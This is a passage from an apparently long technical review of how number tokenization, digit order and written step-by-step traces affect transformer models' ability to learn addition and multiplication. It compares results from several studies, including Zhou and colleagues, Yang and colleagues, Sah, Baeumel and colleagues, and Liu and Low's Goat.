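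The training sets had between 8,192 and 524,288 different sums or products, with operand lengths spread as evenly as possible from one to ten digits. The text contained problems and answers but no traces, and Zhou and colleagues trained the models to predict only the answers. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from the pretrained Pythia weights.

When trained from scratch, models with single-digit tokens needed fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, and this was still true of larger networks. For multiplication, the advantage grew with more training data. However, the models got so few long products right that Zhou and colleagues had to use measures of partial credit, such as the number of digits that would have to change to correct an answer. One model with 1.4 billion weights solved 1.8% of products of two three-digit numbers and none of two four-digit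 numbers. Single-digit tokens brought the answers closer to the correct ones, but the models still didn't learn to multiply long numbers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to how often each token occurs. A ten-digit number contains either ten single-digit tokens from a set of ten or four tokens from a set of 1,000, so the average single-digit token appears 250 times as often. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) make a similar point in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, asking how often the token 153 must appear before a model "knows" how it differs from 154.

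The difference is even greater for pairs of tokens. In the smallest training set for addition, each of the 100 pairs of digits comes up about 300 times. In base 1000, the same sums contain at most 33,000 column additions, which cover about 3% of the million possible pairs.

The base-1000 tokens are also unevenly distributed, with 0 to 9 about ten times as common as the others. When digits are grouped from the right, every number with one, four, seven or ten digits begins with a one-digit group. This is a simpler explanation than the one raised by Zhou and colleagues, who wonder whether the imbalance has "deeper roots in number theory". Because the one-digit tokens are so common, most three-digit tokens are even rarer than the average token.

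This comparison used the same number of examples for each base, but the base-10 text has a little over twice as many tokens as the base-1000 text. Zhou and colleagues packed the examples into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the base-10 models probably had about twice as many weight updates. This could account for part of their advantage. Zhou and colleagues say that they couldn't search for the best settings for every configuration, and that training sometimes seemed to collapse.

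After fine-tuning, the three bases did about equally well on addition. Zhou and colleagues count this in favour of base 10, because Pythia's pretraining on multi-digit tokens should have made base 1000 easier. But Pythia's own tokenizer splits numbers from the left, so that 31415926535 becomes 314|159|265|35, and all three versions, including base 1000, had to adapt to a new way of splitting numbers.

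### More digits without more tokens

A number can have more digits than any in training without having more tokens:

| Digits in the number | Base 10 | Base 100 | Base 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (longest in training) | 10 tokens | 5 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 11 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 13 | 13 | 7 | 5 |

A fine-tuned base-1000 model was 90% accurate when it added an 11-digit number and a number of up to eight digits. An 11-digit number has four tokens, and its first token has two digits, whereas the four-token numbers in training had always started with a single-digit token. Once an operand had five tokens, accuracy quickly fell to zero. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only 11-digit numbers, they might have concluded that three-digit tokens help with length generalisation, even though those numbers had no more tokens than numbers in training.

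They examined the mistakes of fine-tuned models on numbers with more tokens than any in training. These are some of the examples they print:

| Base | Problem | Model's answer | What the model seems to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83186863480 + 3 | 8318686351 | Dropped the final 0 and added 3 to the 8 before it |
| 10 | 39682995318 + 2 | 3968299534 | Dropped the 8 and added 2 to the 1, plus a carry from 8 + 2 |
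| 100 | 1\|63\|47\|53\|10\|81 + 2 | 1\|63\|47\|53\|12\|83 | Added 2 to both of the last two tokens |
| 1000 | 8\|748\|392\|297\|087 + 2 | 8\|748\|392\|299\|089 | Added 2 to both of the last two tokens |
| 1000 | 8\|172\|938\|472\|837 + 494 | 8\|172\|938\|966 | Dropped 837 and added 494 to 472, without a carry from 837 + 494 |

Models in all three bases sometimes ignored the tokens beyond the trained length and added the shorter number to what was left of the longer one. Lee and colleagues' small model made much the same mistake with a detailed trace, reading 8465 as 846. Zhou and colleagues' base 10 model still produced the carry from the digit it had dropped, but their base 100 and base 1000 models did not. They conclude that the larger bases make it harder to tell tokens apart and to learn the operation on each pair of tokens.

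This is weak evidence for single-digit tokens. The examples are hand-picked, with no count of how often each error occurs. The base-10 answers are also wrong. A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion weights got none of 5,000 sums right when one operand had 11 to 15 digits and the other had one to five. Its answers were typically too small by a factor of 10 for each digit beyond the tenth, which is what dropping digits would produce in base 10.

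The models trained from scratch did even worse. Given 26350789807 + 1, one of them output 2635079091, as if it had dropped the last digit and then added 111.

The fine-tuned models sometimes multiplied a longer number by a single digit correctly. The base-10 model computed 92985744447 × 6 = 557914466682 correctly, even though the longer operand had one more token than any in training. Zhou and colleagues' base-1000 example is also correct, but its 11-digit operand has only four tokens. The models trained from scratch got none of the longer products right. They usually wrote the beginning and end of the answer correctly, with repeated or meaningless tokens in between.

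### The same comparison with other networks

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Number Cookbook*, a study of how well models handle integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. They trained networks with 0.9 billion weights from scratch on numbers of one to eight digits, using tokens of one, two or three digits. They aligned the digit groups by place value, which for integers means grouping from the right. Each network learned a single task (adding integers, adding decimals or multiplying integers), and none used a trace.

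Single-digit tokens gave the best accuracy on all three tasks, by a large margin on numbers longer than those in training. Networks with 0.1 billion and 3 billion weights gave similar results. Larger tokens did better as the network grew, but never clearly outperformed single digits. Single-digit models were also more likely to write an answer of the right length.

This is stronger evidence for single-digit tokens on longer numbers than the examples from Pythia. It isn't clear why Yang and colleagues found a difference between the kinds of token when the Pythia models mostly failed, but position encoding may be part of the reason. In a separate experiment with smaller networks, Yang and colleagues found that rotary encoding, which Pythia uses, led models to rely on a shortcut tied to the lengths they were trained on. Models with ALiBi or no position encoding generalised better to longer lengths.

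Yang and colleagues also tested a tokenizer that splits the same number in different places at random. It was more accurate on longer numbers than the regular multi-digit tokenizers, perhaps because the model can't rely on a fixed split, but less accurate than single-digit tokenization.

Larger vocabularies often help with ordinary words but don't help with numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that a few words make up most of a text, while number tokens are spread much more evenly. A model can do well on text without mastering its rare words, but to do arithmetic it needs nearly every number token. Each extra digit per token also makes the number vocabulary ten times larger.

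Zhou and colleagues note that larger tokens represent the same text with fewer tokens, so a model answers faster and costs less to run. They suggest that a developer may accept less efficient training in return.

### Changing the tokens of a pretrained model

If single digits are easier to learn from, a developer might want to switch an existing model to single-digit tokens and fine-tune it. Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which was pretrained on three-digit tokens. They first fine-tuned it with its original three-digit tokens on a mixture of all their number tasks, without traces. After only 800 training steps, its accuracy improved considerably on many tasks, and it matched or beat GPT-4o on some, such as adding decimals.

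They then repeated the fine-tuning with different number tokens, position encodings or number formats. The changes disrupted what the model had already learned, and accuracy dropped substantially. None of the altered versions outperformed ordinary fine-tuning or even the original Llama.

In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, single-digit tokens did about as well as larger ones after fine-tuning. The two results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues compared three new schemes with each other, while Yang and colleagues compared new schemes with the one used in pretraining. The tasks also differed, since each Pythia model was trained only on bare sums or bare products, while Llama was trained on dozens of tasks at once.

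### Correct results in unfamiliar tokens

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) shows what can go wrong when only the tokens change. Sah built a small calculator into the weights of two existing models without any training. When the model writes a simple calculation followed by an equals sign, the calculator works out the result and makes the model write it. The original network then continues its reasoning.

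One of the models was IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which has tokens of one to three digits. An early version of the calculator wrote every result in single-digit tokens. Sah tested this version on the first 60 problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the model writes its working before the answer. The original Granite solved 41 of the 60. With the calculator it solved 22, all of which the original had also solved.

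The calculator was not making arithmetic mistakes. In 18 of the 19 lost problems, its results were exactly right, but Granite misused them in the next step. (In the other problem, the calculator never switched on.) Sah prints examples like these:

| Correct result | Tokens written | What Granite wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6\|4 | a final answer of 6.4 |
| 80 | 8\|0 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 84 | 8\|4 | 840 / 12 = 70 |
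| 1245 | 1\|2\|4\|5 | 1.2.4.5 / 15 |
| 1250 | 1\|2\|5\|0 | "Wait, that's wrong" |

Sah attributes five of the failures to Granite treating the digits as a decimal or a software version number, since separate digits mostly occur in these forms in ordinary text. In nine others, Granite copied the wrong number of digits. It normally copies a two-digit or three-digit number as a single token, so when the digits are separate, it may copy only the first or add an extra one. In the remaining four, Granite's output began to express doubt about a correct result.

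To check that the calculator wasn't causing the errors, Sah took two of the problems and gave the unmodified Granite the same text, changing only how the last number was split into tokens. With 1|2|4|5, it continued with 1.2.4.5. With 1|245, it wrote 1245 / 15 = 83, which is correct. When Sah changed the calculator to write tokens of one to three digits, Granite with the calculator solved 42 of the 60 problems, one more than the original model.

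A test on 100 GSM8K problems compared more ways of writing the results. Accuracy was 36% with single digits, 35% with single digits separated by spaces, and 73% with three-digit tokens. Grouping digits from the right made no difference, but most of the numbers in the failures Sah lists have only two or three digits, so they fit in one token either way. The other model, Qwen 3.5 4B, uses single-digit tokens and lost no accuracy when the calculator wrote single digits, so the first model did worse because single-digit tokens were unfamiliar to it.

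The result for spaced digits is compatible with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-3 learned to add from traces that list the digits separately. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on a thousand of these traces, while Sah tested Granite without fine-tuning it on the new tokens. Sah's experiment therefore measures the immediate loss in performance, not the loss that remains after training.

On calculations without surrounding text, Granite was slightly less accurate with the familiar, longer tokens (97.1%) than with single digits (99.4%), because it sometimes kept writing digits after the calculator had finished. For example, it turned the correct answer 5227 into 522784.

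These failures help to explain why it is hard to change a pretrained model's number tokens. The model has to learn to add numbers written in the new tokens, and also relearn how to copy a number, recognise where it ends and use it in the next step. In a trace, the model has to reuse earlier results, so it can do every calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer by misreading or miscopying one of them. Fine-tuning on bare sums gives it little practice at reusing results.

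### Traces in steps of three digits

Another option is to keep the model's tokens and design the trace around them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on traces in which the prompt contains a short Python program and the model writes out what happens as the program runs. Their addition program processes three digits at a time, starting from the right. For 4867 + 5386, the model adds 867 and 386 first, then 4, 5 and the carry.

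These steps don't match the tokens at first, because Llama splits the first operand as 486|7. The model has to take digits from both tokens to write 867, which then becomes a single token. So the trace regroups the number from the right, as GPT-3.5 did when it restated a problem with commas.

Three-digit steps also have to preserve zeros inside a number. Yang and colleagues' printed program omits this, so a model that followed it literally would compute 500 + 505 as 15 instead of 1005. Their example trace does write 63 as 063, so the training data probably kept these zeros.

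They don't report the accuracy of these traces for adding integers, but they do for other tasks:

| Task | Length | Fine-tuned without a trace | Fine-tuned with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding decimals | 6 digits | 79% | 100% |
| Multiplying fractions | 3 digits | 20% | 88% |
| Remainder after division | 6 digits | 8% | 67% |
| Remainder after division | 7 digits | 5% | 43% |

The traces improved accuracy considerably but were very long. Yang and colleagues limited each problem to 2,000 tokens in training and testing, which was too few for adding seven-digit decimals. Answering with a trace also took about 17 times as long as answering without one. The model always used Llama's own tokens, and Yang and colleagues did not test it on lengths missing from the training data.

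### The combination these experiments leave out

None of these studies varies the number tokens, the presence of a trace and the test length together:

| Experiment | Compares number tokens | Compares with and without a trace | Tests longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Yang and colleagues, from scratch | yes | no | yes |
| Yang and colleagues, Python traces | no | yes | no |
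| Sah | yes, for the calculator's results | no | no |

The evidence for single-digit tokens comes from models that answer directly. It may not apply to models that write traces, because a trace changes what the model has to compute in each forward pass.

A direct test would train four versions of the same network, using either single-digit tokens or three-digit tokens grouped from the right, each with and without a step-by-step trace. The trace would process one token per step, and the test numbers would have more tokens than any in training under both schemes. If the trace helped the model add longer numbers only with single-digit tokens, transfer of the skill would depend on the tokenizer. If it helped with both, the choice of tokens would mainly affect how much training the model needs.

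## Whether the input or the output tokens matter

Changing a model's tokeniser changes the tokens in both the problem and the answer, so a drop in accuracy could come from trouble reading the operands or writing the result. In September 2026, Baeumel and colleagues separated these effects by training small models whose operands and answers use different tokens. They argue that the answer's tokens matter more, because they determine how much the model has to work out in a single forward pass.

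### One prediction or three

Training computes one loss for each output token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and grows as that probability falls. If the answer to 347 + 231 is a single token, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(578)$$

With single-digit tokens in reversed format, it is

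$$L = -\log p(8) - \log p(7 \mid 8) - \log p(5 \mid 8, 7)$$

where $p(7 \mid 8)$ is the probability of a 7 once the model has the 8. The single token is one choice among 1,000 options, and the digits are three choices among ten. For a random guess, the total loss is the same either way, because $\log 1000 = 3 \log 10$, but only the digit model's loss shows which digits were wrong.

A model that outputs a number as a single token can still get partial credit, so Baeumel and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say it gets none. If the model has learned only the units column and the units digit is 8, it can divide its probability among the hundred numbers that end in 8. Its loss then falls by $\log 10$, exactly as much as the digit model's. But it first has to learn which hundred tokens end in 8, because nothing in the vocabulary marks 8, 18 and 28 as related.

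Writing an answer in single digits therefore resembles writing a very short trace, because each digit has its own target and forward pass, and the next pass can use that digit to work out the carry. This comparison is an inference from the paper, since Baeumel and colleagues didn't train on traces and explicitly leave written intermediate results aside. It fits Lee and colleagues' finding that reversed answers alone were enough for perfect three-digit addition, while traces mainly reduced the number of examples needed. But a trace can also contain column sums and carries, which never appear in an answer.

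### Four versions of one small model

The experiment used a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights, trained from scratch to add two numbers whose sum is at most 999. The vocabulary had a token for every number from 0 to 999. A model with single-digit tokens used only the tokens for 0 to 9, so the same network could handle either kind of token in the operands and in the answer. The loss covered only the answer.

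All numbers were reversed, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This lets a model with one token per digit write each digit without first computing the ones after it. When each whole number is a single token, reversal only changes which token stands for which number.

| Operands | Answer | Example | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 7\|4\|3 + 1\|3\|2 = 8\|7\|5 | 100% |
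| Whole numbers | Digits | 743 + 132 = 8\|7\|5 | 98.6% |
| Digits | Whole number | 7\|4\|3 + 1\|3\|2 = 875 | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 743 + 132 = 875 | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 models in total, using 18 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each for every version. The accuracies are averages over each version's five best checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), tested on 500 sums left out of training, so they show what the best runs achieved rather than a typical run.

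The 98.9% doesn't fit the claim well. If only the answer's tokens mattered, the two versions that didn't split the answer into digits should have done about equally badly. Instead, splitting the operands into digits helped as much as splitting the answer. From these figures alone, the model needs at least one of the two split into digits, and it hardly matters which.

The evidence that the answer's tokens matter comes more from the training curves, which cover all ten seeds at a learning rate of 0.0001. The versions with digit answers learned quickly and reliably, while those with whole-number answers were less accurate and didn't learn reliably, whichever tokens the operands used. But all five checkpoints behind the 98.9% came from runs with a learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, some models with digit operands learned to write whole-number answers almost perfectly.

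The curves show how reliably the models learn at one setting, while the checkpoints give the best result across many. Together they support the more limited claim that tokenising answers as whole numbers makes learning less reliable, but that tokenising operands as digits and choosing suitable settings can make up for much of this.

When both operands and answer were whole numbers, almost every wrong answer had a wrong units digit. The units digit was wrong in 14.3% of the test problems and the hundreds digit in 3.6%. Similarly, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues found that the leading digits were learned first in sums of four numbers.

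### What the model knows before it answers

Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether the models work out later digits in advance. They recorded each model's internal state at the equals sign, before it had written anything, and trained probes to identify the answer's digits from that state. A probe is a very small classifier, here usually a single layer. If it can identify a digit, the internal state contains that digit in an easily readable form.

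With digit answers, the probes could read only the units digit, which the model was about to write. They did little better than chance (10%) on the other two. With whole-number answers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, though they read the units digit less well when the operands were also whole numbers. A slightly larger probe did better on that digit, so the model may store it in a form that a single-layer probe can't easily read.

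Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in normal digit order, where the first digit can depend on carries from the lower columns. The later digits became easier to read even when the answer was in single digits:

| Operands | Second answer digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
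| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

A carry into the hundreds gives some information about the tens digit, since a column that carries is more likely to leave a small digit. A probe given only the carry would get the tens digit right roughly 20% of the time. The model with digit operands did slightly better than this, while the model with whole-number operands seems to have computed most of the answer before writing its first digit. The two versions differ only in their operand tokens, so those tokens affect what the model computes. Baeumel and colleagues don't explain this difference.

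The best checkpoints in normal order fit the original claim better than those in reversed order. Both versions with digit answers reached 100%, while those with whole-number answers averaged 95.7% with digit operands and 89.9% with whole-number operands. Reversing the digits doesn't change the task when every number is one token, so the difference between this 89.9% and the 85.3% average in reversed order indicates roughly how noisy these results are.

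### How later digits affect earlier steps

Baeumel and colleagues base their prediction about the probes on the idea that the loss at each position depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. This is true of the loss, but in a transformer, later positions read the internal states of earlier ones, so during training an error in the third digit also adjusts the computation at the equals sign. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which information about later tokens can arise. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for later use that doesn't help it predict the current token. With "breadcrumbs", what it computes for the current token also happens to help later.

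Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training models in which the loss at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task that requires preparation, these models did little better than one that always answers zero. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 performed only slightly worse with this restriction, but the drop was larger for a model with 2.8 billion weights.

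In normal digit order, a carry is a breadcrumb, since the model needs it for the first digit. In reversed order, training could have taught the model to prepare the tens digit at the equals sign, but probing found little evidence of this, perhaps because the model can easily compute that digit in the next pass.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way a model can learn features that it doesn't need for the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a skill it learns for predicting one token can also appear at positions where it isn't needed. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello represented squares less well when those squares didn't affect the next legal move. What a model represents therefore depends strongly on what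 the next token requires, but isn't strictly limited to it.

### Separate corrections in a single pass

Splitting an answer into digits gives each digit its own loss, but it also gives the model more forward passes. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, describe a method that provides separate losses without the extra passes. It treats each number as one token, whatever its length, and represents the number $x$ by a point on a circle for each decimal place:

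$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right), \qquad T = 10, 100, 1000, \ldots$$

The circle for $T = 10$ gives the units digit, because 8, 18 and 28 all land on the same point. To write a number, the model produces two values for each digit, and the program picks the nearest of ten points on a circle. Each digit has its own ten-way loss, but one forward pass produces all the digits.

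A transformer with about 38 million weights, trained from scratch with this method, added six-digit decimals with 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples. Models with single-digit tokens or Llama's number tokens needed 64 times as many examples. So a model can learn exact addition without writing the digits one at a time. Similarly, the auxiliary loss of Bai, Pres and colleagues, which corrected a small model on each column total, let it learn multiplication without a step-by-step trace.

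However, separate losses can't fully explain this result. Single-digit tokens also give each digit its own loss, but models using them needed far more data. The circles also make the operands' digits easy to read, so part of the improvement may come from the input.

### Evidence from larger models

The makers of large models rarely use different tokens for problems and answers, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied how existing models add three-digit numbers when no carrying is needed. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, where such a number is one token, they found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. When they gave Llama 3 the problem 347 + 231 but replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, the answer changed from 578 to 573. For Llama 3 8B, such swaps made the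 intended answer the most probable in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

Gemma 2 writes one digit at a time. At the equals sign, it had a very large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that mostly disappeared in later layers, and none for the units. This matches the small models that used normal digit order, which also prepared the next digit and some information about the one after it. But Gemma's operands are also tokenised as single digits, and its training data and design differ from the other models', so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the answer's tokens.

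*Convergent Evolution* (April 2026) reports a controlled comparison with larger tokens, using transformers with about 300 million weights trained from scratch on six-digit addition. One tokenizer split numbers into groups of up to three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. As in the comparisons of numeral bases, switching tokenizers changed the tokenization of the operands and the answer together.

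The model learned vectors that reflect the structure of the numbers with three-digit tokens, but not with six-digit tokens. With three-digit tokens, a simple probe could predict from a token's vector whether the number was even and what its last digit was.

The proposed explanation comes from what each answer token requires. When a number spans several tokens, each token of the sum is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

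where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the operand tokens in the same place and $\gamma_i$ is the carry into it. The result wraps around at 1,000, as when 867 + 386 leaves 253 and carries 1, which pushes the model towards circular patterns like those built into FoNE. When the whole sum is one token, nothing wraps around, so training doesn't favour this structure over others. These networks also use the same vector to read a token and to write it, so pressure from the answers shapes how the model reads the operands.

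The missing structure may also have a simpler cause. A vocabulary with a token for nearly every six-digit number is about a thousand times larger, so each token appears far less often in training. The paper doesn't report how accurately the model with six-digit tokens could add.

*Convergent Evolution* also reports results for a network nearly a hundred times larger than the small models, trained on sums of up to 999 with every number as a single token, the same task as in the version that reached 85.3%. With the common optimiser AdamW, training succeeded with one random seed and failed with the other. In a second experiment, on nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens, all runs reached nearly perfect accuracy. Each answer token was still one choice among 1,000, so a choice of that size isn't too hard in itself. The nine-digit task also provides far more different sums to learn from than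 the smaller task, which has only about 500,000.

### How far the result extends

Baeumel and colleagues tested only three-digit addition, without traces or numbers longer than those in training. Their experiment doesn't show whether writing answers in single-digit tokens helps a model add longer numbers, or whether a trace would close the gap between the versions.

It also makes the operands unusually easy to learn. Each model was trained on about 51 million sums over 200,000 steps, so each whole-number operand token appeared about 100,000 times on average, which is plenty for learning which digits it stands for. GPT-3 was given far fewer examples by Lee and colleagues, who used 1,000 simplified traces, and its two smaller versions mostly failed to learn addition from them.

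Three-digit operands also can't be misaligned when each is a single token. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 needed digits grouped from right to left in both the operands and the answer. The new result is about token size, so it doesn't contradict this finding about where token boundaries fall.

### How rarely papers mention number tokens

If the answer's tokens change the task that a model learns, a comparison between models should at least state which tokens they use. Few of the 120 papers that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed did so. They chose papers with words such as "math", "number" or "arithmetic" in the title, searched each one for the word "token" and sorted them into four groups:

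| Papers | How they deal with number tokens |
|---|---|
| 83 | compare single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning the difference |
| 20 | test only one kind of model, without giving tokenization as a reason |
| 6 | include a model whose tokenizer is not public, so the comparison is unclear |
| 11 | mention number tokenization |

Of the 11 papers, three compare models with different number tokens and discuss how this affects the comparison. Four use only one kind and describe this as a deliberate choice, two train their own models, and two mention the subject only as background. All 11 discuss tokenization as it affects the numbers in the model's input, not the numbers it has to output.

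The survey doesn't show that any of the 83 comparisons reached a wrong conclusion, and Baeumel and colleagues say that the effect may be negligible in some of them. The survey also sorts models into only two groups. It puts GPT-2, which has irregular number tokens, with Llama 3, which has regular groups of three, so a paper that compares these two would not count as mixing tokenizers.

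## Fine-tuning Llama models on written-out multiplication

Unlike most researchers in this field, Liu and Low (*Goat*, 2023) explain their results mainly by the tokenizer. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model that has 7 billion weights and gives each digit its own token, on about a million arithmetic questions, and called the result Goat. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the training fits on one 24 GB graphics card.

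The training problems covered all four operations. Operands for addition and subtraction had up to 16 digits, products had up to 12, and quotients had up to six. Liu and Low's program drew numbers evenly from different orders of magnitude, so short numbers were as common as long ones. The questions used hundreds of different phrasings, such as "What is 8914/64?".

### Which problems get a trace

Liu and Low first fine-tuned the model on one kind of problem at a time to find out what it could learn to answer directly. They call a task "learnable" if the model reaches high accuracy within a preset number of passes through the data. Only the tasks that failed this test got a trace:

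| Task | Example | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1270769 + 264985867430 | no |
| Subtraction | 40920 − 6173772696 | no |
| Multiplication by one digit | 591714761929184 × 4 | no |
| Division by one digit | 339229815457 ÷ 4 | no |
| Multiplication of two longer numbers | 6983387 × 16919 | yes |
| Division by a longer number | 64729486 ÷ 472 | yes |

"Unlearnable" is too strong for the last two rows. Shen and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers directly, using padded operands and reversed products. Liu and Low trained LLaMA to multiply two-digit numbers directly, but it needed nearly ten passes through every possible two-digit product to reach about 90% accuracy. With a trace, it reached similar accuracy in one pass. The trace therefore made learning much faster, as it did for addition in Lee and colleagues' small models.

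For 397 × 4429, Goat writes:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Copy the problem | `397 × 4429` |
| Split the smaller number | `= 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7)` |
| Expand the brackets | `= 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7` |
| Work out the products | `= 1328700 + 398610 + 31003` |
| Add the first two terms | `= 1727310 + 31003` |
| Add the rest | `= 1758313` |

Splitting the smaller number keeps the trace short, because each of its digits adds a term. The model never writes a carry. It works out 4429 × 300 in one step, leading digit first, and adds two long numbers the same way. The trace therefore works only because the model has also learned to do these tasks without a trace. Kasliwal later also proposed adding two terms at a time.

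The division trace repeatedly subtracts a multiple of the divisor. For 8914 ÷ 64, the model subtracts 64 × 100, then 64 × 30, then 64 × 9, which leaves 18, so the answer is 139 remainder 18. The hard part is choosing 100, 30 and 9, because at each step the model has to find, without any working, the largest digit whose product fits into what is left.

Goat added and subtracted new numbers with nearly perfect accuracy, and it was far more accurate than GPT-4 at multiplying and dividing long numbers. On the arithmetic problems in BIG-bench, a general test of language models, it matched or beat PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights that had worked examples in its prompt. Dietz and Klakow point out that these problems are fairly short, with numbers of up to five digits.

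Liu and Low found that Goat extrapolated poorly to numbers longer than those in its training data, despite its single-digit tokens and step-by-step traces. They do not expect reasonable answers outside the training range, and suggest training on longer numbers, which costs more.

### Whether single-digit tokens explain Goat's accuracy

Liu and Low fine-tuned other pretrained models on the same data, including Bloom, OPT, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but none matched LLaMA. They attribute this mainly to LLaMA's consistent tokenisation of numbers. They also cite an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models that tokenised numbers inconsistently barely learned two-digit addition and got no five-digit sums right.

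Their list of token codes shows how each model splits numbers:

| Model | 748 | 7481 | 74815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7\|4\|8 | 7\|4\|8\|1 | 7\|4\|8\|1\|5 |
| GPT-4 | 748 | 748\|1 | 748\|15 |
| Bloom | 748 | 748\|1 | 748\|15 |
| OPT | 748 | 7\|481 | 748\|15 |
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX | 7\|48 | 7\|481 | 7\|48\|15 |

OPT and Pythia fit the explanation well. Adding one digit to 748 changes where OPT puts the first boundary, and adding another changes it back. (Pythia does split 31415926535 into neat groups of three, but those are the digits of pi, which are probably common enough in text to have tokens of their own.)

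Tokenisation explains Bloom's results less well. In these examples, Bloom splits numbers exactly as GPT-4 does, and Liu and Low observe that GPT-4 is very good at adding and subtracting large numbers directly. If Bloom fails where GPT-4 succeeds, something other than tokenisation must account for at least part of the difference.

The models also differ in pretraining text, training time and network design, any of which could affect how well they did arithmetic before fine-tuning. ChatGLM would have been a useful check, because it also splits numbers into single digits, but Liu and Low left it for future work. Changing LLaMA's number tokens wouldn't settle the question either, since Yang and colleagues found that such a change makes a pretrained model less accurate.

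The explanation is still plausible for addition, since networks that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch also learned direct addition best with single-digit tokens. There is a little evidence against it for the multiplication trace. Liu and Low gave GPT-4 three worked examples of each trace, and in the two answers they print, for 58061 × 3569 and 262122 ÷ 591, GPT-4 carried out every step correctly. Two answers are too few to judge accuracy, but they show that a model with three-digit tokens can follow these traces.

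### Teaching Llama 3.2 the parts before the whole

Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, fine-tuned a newer and smaller Llama model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on multiplication. Its tokeniser groups digits from the left into tokens of up to three digits. The problems were much easier than Goat's, since each multiplied a four- to six-digit number by a single digit.

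Their trace goes through the long number from the right and describes each action in words, such as "digit 1 of 5847 is 7". For 5847 × 2, the calculation goes like this:

| Digit of 5847 | Calculation | Answer so far | Tokens of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 × 2 = 14, carry 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 | 94 | 94 |
| 8 | 8 × 2 = 16, carry 1 | 694 | 694 |
| 5 | 5 × 2 + 1 = 11, carry 1 | 1694 | 169\|4 |
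| – | the last carry goes in front | 11694 | 116\|94 |

Before training the model on whole traces, Ben Slama and Armetta trained it on the individual steps. It memorised the 100 products of two single digits and 1,000 small sums such as 12 + 6. It then learned to extract a digit from a number, and finally to join one number to the front of another, so that 16 and 375347 give 16375347.

| Sub-skill | Training examples | Accuracy when trained alone | Accuracy after all the sub-skills |
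|---|---|---|---|
| Small products and sums | 1,100 | 100% | 99.81% |
| Extracting a digit | 3,500 | 97.6% | 99% |
| Joining numbers | 3,500 | 99.2% | 99.53% |

Single-digit tokens would make joining trivial, because the model could write the new digits and then copy the old tokens unchanged. With Llama 3.2's tokens, putting 16 in front of 375|347 gives 163|753|47, which contains none of the original tokens. Extraction would also be much easier. The model would still have to count to the right position, but the digit there would be its own token, so the model wouldn't have to extract it from a token like 584. Separating 14 into 4 and 1 would also be copying. The products and sums would be small facts to memorise with either kind of token.

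The last stage used 1,800 complete traces, with another 200 problems for testing. The model that had already learned the sub-skills solved 42.1% of the test problems. A copy that Ben Slama and Armetta trained only on the complete traces solved 13.5%.

The sub-skill results imply that the model's low accuracy comes mostly from putting the steps together, not from tokenisation. A five-digit problem takes five extractions, five or six joins and about ten small calculations. If the model performed each of these as reliably as it did in isolation, and errors were independent, it would solve about nine problems in ten.

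The model often didn't finish its trace, so Ben Slama and Armetta asked it to continue, up to ten times, until a program found the closing sentence. They describe this as part of their method but don't say whether they did the same for the copy without sub-skill training. That copy also had 8,100 fewer training examples, so the gain of nearly 29 percentage points may not come entirely from the sub-skills.

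The training data may also number digits inconsistently. In the trace, "digit 1" of 5847 is 7, counting from the right. In the printed example of the extraction task, the third digit of 393721 is 3, which is correct only when counting from the left. If the rest of the extraction data follows that example, the model practised finding digits from the left and then had to find them from the right.

### Two studies that differ in almost everything

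Comparing the two Llama studies seems to strongly favour single-digit tokens. Liu and Low found multiplication by one digit so easy for their model that they gave it no trace, while Llama 3.2 failed on most such problems even with a trace.

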